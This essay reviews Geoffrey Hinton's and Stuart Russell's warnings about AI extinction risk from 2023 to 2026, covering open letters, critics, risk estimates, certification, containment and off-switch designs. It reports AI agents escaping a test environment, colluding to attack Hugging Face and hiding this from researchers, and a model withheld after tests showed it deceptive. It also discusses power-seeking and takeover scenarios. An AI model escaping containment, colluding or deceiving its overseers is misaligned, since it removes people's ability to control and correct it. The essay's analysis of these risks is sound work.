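LeCun's better reply was that it would be relatively easy to design AI systems whose objectives align with people's. If he is right, a system might calculate that control would be useful and still leave people in charge, because its objectives match theirs. Russell's Midas examples suggest that writing such objectives is harder than LeCun thought. In 2023 neither side could settle the matter by experiment, because no machine more intelligent than people existed.

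Hinton also overstated his case when he said that AI systems would "immediately" adopt the subgoal of getting more power. A machine with a small task may have little use for extra control, and one that expects its owners to catch it may decide that trying is not worth the risk. The evolutionary argument is weaker still. It requires machines that can copy themselves without their developers choosing which copies to keep. That could happen after people had lost control, but it does not explain how they would lose it.

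### Against a pause, for the statement

In an interview from London on 5 May, published as Reuters' *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent'* (2023), Hinton called a pause "utterly unrealistic". But he also said that AI was an existential risk, close enough that people "ought to be working very hard right now" on what to do about it. He thought it might prove more urgent than climate change, which at least has a clear remedy, to stop burning carbon. With AI, he said, "it's not at all clear what you should do".

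His main objection to a pause was competition between countries. "I don't think there's any chance whatsoever of getting a pause," he told Lazarus, arguing that China would carry on if the West stopped. He told the BBC that China "would just get a big lead". Hinton said that Ilya Sutskever, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, was also worried but did not think OpenAI would solve the problem by stopping its research.

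This is a good argument against a pause by American companies alone, but the pause letter called for one that covered all the key developers. Hinton thought nobody would get such an agreement. That is a prediction about politics, and he told the BBC that he was an expert on the science, not policy. The Future of Life Institute's answer was that other countries could not catch up in six months. This deals with part of his worry, but only if the pause ended on time.

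Hinton's second objection, which would have applied even if China had agreed, was that he expected AI to do more good than harm in the short term, especially in medicine. He asked Lazarus to imagine a doctor who had seen 100 million patients, including dozens with the same rare condition as the patient being seen. On the day of the Reuters interview, he wrote on Twitter that developers should carry on but put "comparable resources into making sure it's safe", as Daniel reports. This was also a large request, because it would have changed how companies used their money and staff, but it didn't require them to stop development.

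He did think that rival governments could cooperate on some things. Brown, an editor at the MIT Sloan School of Management, quotes him as saying in his conference talk that "we're all in the same boat" on the existential threat. A country that finds a way to keep AI under control loses little by sharing it, since a machine that escaped anywhere could harm everyone. A pause is harder to agree on because a country that secretly breaks it gains a lead over the others.

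The extinction statement suited these views because Hinton could sign it without asking for a halt, which he thought impossible and did not want. In the autumn he gave Rothman the same reason for refusing the pause letter, that China would not stop for six months. He compared the wish to stop AI to a cancer patient's first wish, to have the disease cut out, and said people had to recognise when that was a fantasy.

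### Objections to the extinction statement

Of the three 2018 Turing Award winners, only LeCun had not signed the statement when it came out. He told Rothman that he was not scared of AI. Other sceptics said the technology was still too immature to threaten anyone's existence. In Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023), Cheryl Rofer, a retired nuclear scientist, dismissed the statement as a bid for attention by "software people" and said that global warming and nuclear weapons, by contrast, were real, existing risks.

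Rofer is right that these dangers are better established, since people have seen what nuclear weapons do and nobody has seen a superintelligence. But the statement said only that reducing the risk from AI should be a priority alongside nuclear war, not that AI was as likely to kill people. Hinton had also told Reuters that he did not want to devalue climate change. As for the technology's immaturity, his warning was about where AI was going, and he had already accepted that the chatbots of the day were not more intelligent than people. He suspected that many sceptics had too much faith in human uniqueness, which may be true of some of them but doesn't answer LeCun's point about design.

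Other critics thought that talk of extinction served the companies' interests. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) cites its columnist Brian Merchant's argument that for someone in Sam Altman's position, "apocalyptic doomsaying" about AI's power "serves your marketing strategy". A product that might end the world must be very powerful, which appeals to customers and investors. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz suggested, the newspaper reported, that the campaign might be linked to AI executives' calls for regulation. Social media companies had previously asked for regulation and then took part when lawmakers wrote the rules. Kantrowitz also noted that the Center for AI Safety's funding was opaque, and the Center did not immediately answer the newspaper's question about it.

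Hendrycks, the Center's director, gave Roose a different explanation. He described the statement as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had worried about the risks in private, and said it was a misconception that only a handful of people in AI held such fears. If executives were voicing the same fears in private, they were not just trying to impress customers, but outsiders had to take Hendrycks's word for those conversations. He also defended the statement's brevity, saying that adding "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. But because the statement named no interventions, a company could sign it without changing anything it was doing.

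The charge of commercial motive fits Hinton less well than Altman. Hinton had left Google before he signed, and he had told interviewers that AI might replace humanity, which was unlikely to help Google sell its products. Commercial motives could also lead companies to play down the risks. LeCun's employer was developing AI too, and had its own reasons to want people to feel relaxed about it. Even if a warning is good for business, that doesn't make it false.

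The argument returned in 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His colleague Evan Hubinger publicly backed him. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that many people took Hubinger's post as either a blunder or fear marketing before Anthropic's planned sale of shares. Axios disagreed, pointing out that Hinton and other leading figures had been saying much the same for years. This makes it unlikely that anyone invented the fear to sell the shares, but it has no bearing on whether the fear is justified.

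The British science writer Philip Ball made a broader case that October in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in *Prospect* magazine. He argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate by cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, which leads the public to assume that the people who build AI know best about its dangers. Ball acknowledges that Hinton, unlike Coxon and Hubinger, is no foot soldier, but thinks interviewers defer to him too.

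Ball has a point about expertise. Hinton's work on neural networks gives him authority on how they learn, but much less on how governments and companies would respond to a dangerous machine. The claim that the industry imposed the story is harder to accept, because Ball himself traces earlier warnings to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking, neither of whom ran an AI company. Hinton's reasoning about control is also simple enough for people outside the field to judge without deferring to him.

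The remaining objection, which Bender and her colleagues had also made to the pause letter, was that fear of extinction would draw attention away from the harm AI was already doing. A writer in Undark predicted that efforts to reduce the risk would amount to vague white papers, workshops led by speculative philosophers and donations to sympathetic computer science laboratories. The writer thought this would cost very little compared with reversing AI's effects on jobs, inequality and the environment, so politicians could appear to act on AI while avoiding the expensive problems.

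Hinton and the Center had also warned of nearer dangers. The Center's list of eight kinds of AI risk included personalised disinformation, and Hinton's immediate worry in May 2023 was that fake text, pictures and videos would flood the internet. He also told Rothman that autonomous weapons should be outlawed. The 22-word statement he signed mentioned none of this, so the objection applies more to the statement than to Hinton. He wanted companies to spend as much on safety as on making AI more powerful, which they could have done without taking money from work on bias or lost jobs.

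## What they have said and asked for since 2023

In July 2026, three years after the extinction statement, more than a thousand employees of the leading AI laboratories signed a similar warning, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which said that AI development could speed up beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. The companies believed they were close to automating AI research, with AI systems doing much of the work of building their successors.

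The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools that a deliberate slowdown would need. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They said each company and each country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, noted that senior executives had signed too. They included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, although Meta's leaders had not signed the extinction statement in 2023. Anca Dragan, who wrote *The Off-Switch Game* with Russell and now works on AI safety at Google, also signed.

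Russell wrote about the letter in the Guardian in August, when it had 1,367 signatures. According to the summary in AInauten's *Experts are warning*, he used it to rebut the view that catastrophic AI risk is science fiction and a fringe belief. The letter is good evidence that the belief is not fringe, because the signatories build these systems and a slowdown could cost them money. It is weaker evidence about the size of the risk, since people who build a technology can misjudge how it will develop.

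A threshold for halting a model is of little use until outsiders can check whether a laboratory has crossed it, and the employees were asking for the means to do that. AInauten called their letter "politically toothless" because it set no threshold, but the pause letter had set one, GPT-4, and no pause followed.

Yicai Global's *AI Expert Stuart Russell Urges AI ‘Arms Race’ End, Safety First* reports that Russell told a reporter at a Shanghai conference in July 2025 that he hoped to reduce the "arms race mentality" among developers. In New Delhi in February 2026, he said it was "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let private companies play Russian roulette with everyone on Earth, according to Business Recorder's *AI ‘arms race’ risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*. Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, reported that he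 thought the heads of the companies wanted to disarm but could not do so unilaterally. If he is right, appeals to their conscience will achieve little, because they already agree.

### Hinton's British interviews in autumn 2026

In an interview in Toronto, published by the Guardian on 13 October 2026, Hinton said that people were "creating alien beings" and had only a couple of years to adapt (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). In May 2023 he had thought machines might take five to twenty years to reason better than people.

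Hinton added that a few years earlier, people had thought the idea of agents going rogue and communicating among themselves was science fiction, "and it's all happened". That July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents had escaped their limits and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Hinton discussed the attack in an interview with the Atlantic, which Ma (2026) summarises in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*. The agents were instructed to work out how to exploit a software flaw. They also worked out how to collaborate, and conspired to hide what they were doing from the researchers.

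Hinton's argument about subgoals was mostly theoretical in 2023, when he had no evidence as good as this attack. He says the agents adopted concealment as a subgoal without being told to. But they had been told to look for a way to hack, so the attack is better evidence that developers can fail to contain their systems than that the systems seek power.

In a second Guardian interview, published on 3 November, Hinton said "it might be that we would have been better off never developing it" (quoted in TechRadar's *‘It might be that we would have been better off’*). He also warned that AI could cause a large-scale incident that year or the next, such as a temporary blackout of financial or power systems (Booth 2026, *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton*). Unlike most of his warnings, this one has a time limit, so it can be checked by the end of 2027.

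Later that month he spoke to Channel 4 News. Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, places him firmly among those who want to slow AI down quickly. He thought developers were close to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds the next version of itself without human help. He was glad that Anthropic warned people about its own technology, but not convinced by its argument that it should keep developing it in case China got there first.

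This position is compatible with what Hinton said in 2023, when he cited China as the reason a pause would never happen. He was predicting what China would do, and one can expect a rival to keep racing without thinking that this justifies joining in. He now wants to try for a slowdown despite the rivalry, which is a change from 2023.

### Hinton's probabilities

Kennedy asked Hinton whether AI might really exterminate mankind, and he replied that there was "a significant chance of that". He has given various answers to this question, some with numbers.

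| Date | Event | Chance | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023, CBS Mornings | AI wipes out humanity | "Not inconceivable" | None given |
| His usual estimate, as reported in October 2026 | AI wipes out humanity | 10 to 20 per cent | The coming decades |
| 21 October 2026, El País | AI "will destroy us" | 1 per cent | None in the headline |
| 20 November 2026, Channel 4 News | AI exterminates mankind | "Significant" | None given |

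All four answers are about people dying out or being destroyed, which is narrower than an AI takeover because a machine could take control and leave people alive. The chance of extinction through a takeover is the chance of a takeover multiplied by the chance that a takeover kills everyone. If those were, for illustration, 50 per cent and 20 per cent, the chance of extinction would be 10 per cent. Quoting 10 to 20 per cent as Hinton's estimate of the chance of a takeover therefore probably makes him sound more optimistic than he is.

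The 1 per cent is harder to explain. It comes from the headline of *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* (Alpañés, 2026), an interview from a science festival in Tenerife in which Hinton also says he is not a doomer. A shorter time span could account for the difference. If "the coming decades" means thirty years and the risk is the same every year, a total of 10 per cent is about 0.35 per cent a year, which would reach 1 per cent after roughly three years. A total of 20 per cent is about 0.74 per cent a year, which would reach 1 per cent after roughly sixteen months. But the yearly risk would presumably rise as AI improved, and the headline gives no time span, so the 1 per cent should not replace the older estimate or count as proof that Hinton has become more hopeful. A month later, he told Channel 4 that the chance was significant.

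Constantin reports that in September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, told the New York Times podcaster Ezra Klein that the 10 to 20 per cent figure was "not grounded on science" and that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Hinton answered in the Guardian that he was not predicting anything specific, only pointing to a serious risk. He said nobody would get on a bus after hearing that it had a 10 per cent chance of crashing.

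Huang is right that the figure is not a measurement. A bus company can work out a crash rate from its records, but there are no past superintelligences from which to calculate one. Hinton's number is an expert's judgement, and the bus comparison does not support it. The comparison does show that people need not know a risk precisely before acting on it. It works about as well at 1 per cent, since few people would board a bus with that chance of crashing. To rebut it, Huang would have to argue that the risk is tiny, and scientific grounds for that are no easier to find.

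Huang's other charge, that every prediction has failed, is overstated. Hinton's confidence in neural networks proved justified, and it is too early to call a forecast about the coming decades wrong. The two men also agree more in practice than their quarrel suggests. Huang told Klein in the same interview that AI laboratories that lack control should not ship their products.

### From no pause to a ban on superintelligence

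Hinton never signed the pause letter, but he has since signed several other appeals. In September 2024 he and other scientists asked for global funds, financed by governments, philanthropists and companies, to support independent research on better technical checks for AI. They also praised a meeting about AI risks that American and Chinese officials had held in Geneva that May (Fortune, 2024). This fitted his view in 2023 that rival countries could cooperate against a shared danger. He also signed an appeal for the United Nations to set up enforced global controls on AI by the end of 2026, according to *AI experts urge UN to draw red lines around the tech*.

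Hinton's biggest step was signing a statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supports it. The statement came from the Future of Life Institute, which also wrote the pause letter, and SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) dates it to 22 October 2025. BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* confirms Hinton's signature. Russell also signed, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, which adds that no leader of an AI company had signed by the end of October.

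The pause letter, which Hinton had refused to sign, proposed a halt of at least six months. The ban in this statement could last for decades if scientists kept disagreeing, but it covered only superintelligence. One of Hinton's objections in 2023 had been that a pause would delay benefits in medicine. A ban on superintelligence would let companies keep building better systems for reading scans.

His other objection, that China would not stop, applies to both documents. The ban may still be easier to negotiate than a pause, because a country that cheats on it may gain a machine it cannot control instead of a lead over its rivals. That gives a government less reason to cheat only if it believes Hinton, and one that does not will be more tempted than ever. Inspectors would also have to decide when a system still in training was about to become superintelligent, which is harder than checking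 whether a training run has passed a fixed amount of computation.

### Approval before release

On 16 September 2026 Hinton spoke at a closed briefing on AI for US senators. Ma reports that he told reporters afterwards that Congress might have only one year left to impose safety measures. By then OpenAI and SpaceX had backed a call from Anthropic to slow development of the most advanced models. Hinton thought this was better than nothing but not good enough, and wanted the government to have independent evaluators test the models.

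Hinton explained the idea in more detail on the podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions* on 6 October. He wants rules for advanced AI similar to those for new drugs. A pharmaceutical company cannot declare a drug safe based on its own tests, but has to give its evidence to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). AI companies currently release a model, watch what happens and fix the faults. Under his proposal, they would have to show that the model was safe before releasing it.

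The senators had liked the comparison with drugs. Hinton came away slightly more optimistic, but he pointed out that senators who attend such briefings are already worried about AI and do not represent the whole Congress. He was less hopeful about President Donald Trump, telling the Guardian that Trump's use of the word "superintelligence" showed he understood "almost nothing" about AI.

Hinton told the Atlantic that regulation should work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes, and that it was not meant to stop people developing things or getting rich. On the podcast he said that AI would not stop and that people should not refuse to use it. He uses it himself, and had recently discussed a thirty-year-old idea for an algorithm with GPT, which designed the experiment, ran the code and returned results in minutes, work that would once have taken about a week.

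This is a little at odds with his wish to slow AI down. A rule that developers must prove their systems safe acts as a brake whenever they can't, and Hinton himself says that nobody yet knows how to keep a superintelligence under control, so an honest regulator would have to refuse permission for one. Approval might be quick for weaker systems, such as a model that helps doctors with diagnosis, and for those the steering wheel is a fair comparison.

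Russell wants much the same thing. In October 2026 he gave an interview to The Information, a technology news site, shortly after OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra. Tests had shown that the model was deceptive and otherwise misaligned, meaning it pursued aims its makers did not want. "I think it's about time," Russell said of the decision in *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. He criticised Anthropic's proposal for a slowdown and called instead for compulsory state certification before a model reaches the market, according to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026). He drew a comparison with passenger aircraft, as he had when he defended the pause letter.

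Certification has a clear advantage over a slowdown. A dangerous model is still dangerous if it takes twice as long to build, whereas a certificate depends on evidence of safety. But Hinton and Russell both describe a check just before release, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from a test environment. Unlike a drug, which does nothing until somebody takes it, an AI agent can do damage while its developers are still testing it, so a regulator would have to supervise the laboratories as well as their products.

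On 13 October, the day his Guardian interview appeared, Hinton joined Yoshua Bengio and about 400 scientists in signing another letter, which called for an international body to set containment standards for AI models capable of hacking. Constantin notes that the body would also record containment failures. The record may prove as useful as the standards. Aviation regulators learn from each accident because airlines have to report it, but a laboratory whose agents escape without attacking anyone has good commercial reasons not to report the escape.

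### Models that nobody can recall

Certification and containment do little about a model that is already on people's own computers. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. In November 2026, Russell warned the Estonian broadcaster ERR that within a year these open-weight models could be powerful enough to pose a threat comparable to giving weapons to billions of people. According to Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026), he particularly feared that users would remove the safeguards and get a model's help in making biological weapons.

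This resembles Russell's argument about autonomous weapons in Manchester in 2021. In both cases, a technology lets one person do harm that once took an organisation. But while a government can seize a shipping container full of drones, it cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Russell therefore suggested building a security lock into computer chips during manufacture, so that users could not remove it. Chips that people already own would still work without one. Governments would also have to agree on what the lock should block and who should hold the keys.

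He also thought the world needed a universal way to shut down AI agents, although it would be difficult to build. It would depend on a cryptographic code that a dangerous model could not decipher, disable or remove by copying itself. The code is meant to work even if the machine has a strong incentive to resist, whereas the off-switch game is about giving a machine an incentive to leave its switch alone. Russell seems to want the code as a second line of defence, which is sensible while companies keep building agents that do not follow his design.

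### Machines that care and machines that are unsure

In 2023 Hinton had no remedy to offer, but by September 2026 he had an idea of what a safe AI should be like. In his interview with the Atlantic, he imagined an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. He said a moderately intelligent system might conclude that the best method was to get rid of people, but a really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world.

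Hinton thought a machine has to care about people as well as understand what they meant. Greater intelligence might make people safer, he thought, if the machine's "main concern is our well-being". But in his view, present systems are mainly concerned with achieving whatever goal someone gives them. His answer recalls his 2023 example of a baby, who gets its way because its mother cares about it.

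Russell would probably find this remedy incomplete. He told The Information that he had first used the term "alignment" for AI goals in 2014 and now regretted it, because people had come to think that the only solution was a perfectly aligned machine that knew exactly what they wanted and helped them get it. He considers that unattainable. He also rejects the idea that developers can align a machine once and then leave it to run.

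Russell's proposed alternative is still the assistance game. He told ERR that AI systems should stay uncertain about their goals and, when they lack information, put humanity's interests above the individual user's. The second requirement matters because he thinks companies train chatbots to please their users, who may like a false answer or want help with a weapon. It is also hard for a machine to meet, because people disagree about what humanity's interests are.

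Russell's machine would also care about people, since its only objective is to satisfy their preferences. The two remedies differ in what happens when the machine is wrong. A machine that is devoted to human well-being and sure that this means the longest possible life might confine people for their own safety and dismiss their protests as mistaken. Russell's machine would treat the same protests as evidence that it had misunderstood what people wanted.

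Hinton told the Atlantic that even a very benevolent superintelligence would often take control away from people, "because that's the way to get stuff done". Russell wants people to keep control, but Hinton seems readier to accept that they may lose some of it. He told Channel 4 News that people needed to work out how to "share the planet" with a superintelligent AI.

Russell has the better case on how to design the machine, because uncertainty gives people a chance to correct a mistake that good intentions alone would not. But this protection may fade when people most need it. Later work on the off-switch game found that a machine that knows more than people do can have a reason to act without asking. People would then depend on how well it cared about them, which is Hinton's concern. A safe superintelligence would probably need both uncertainty and care, and neither man has shown how to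 train them reliably into the large neural networks that companies are building.
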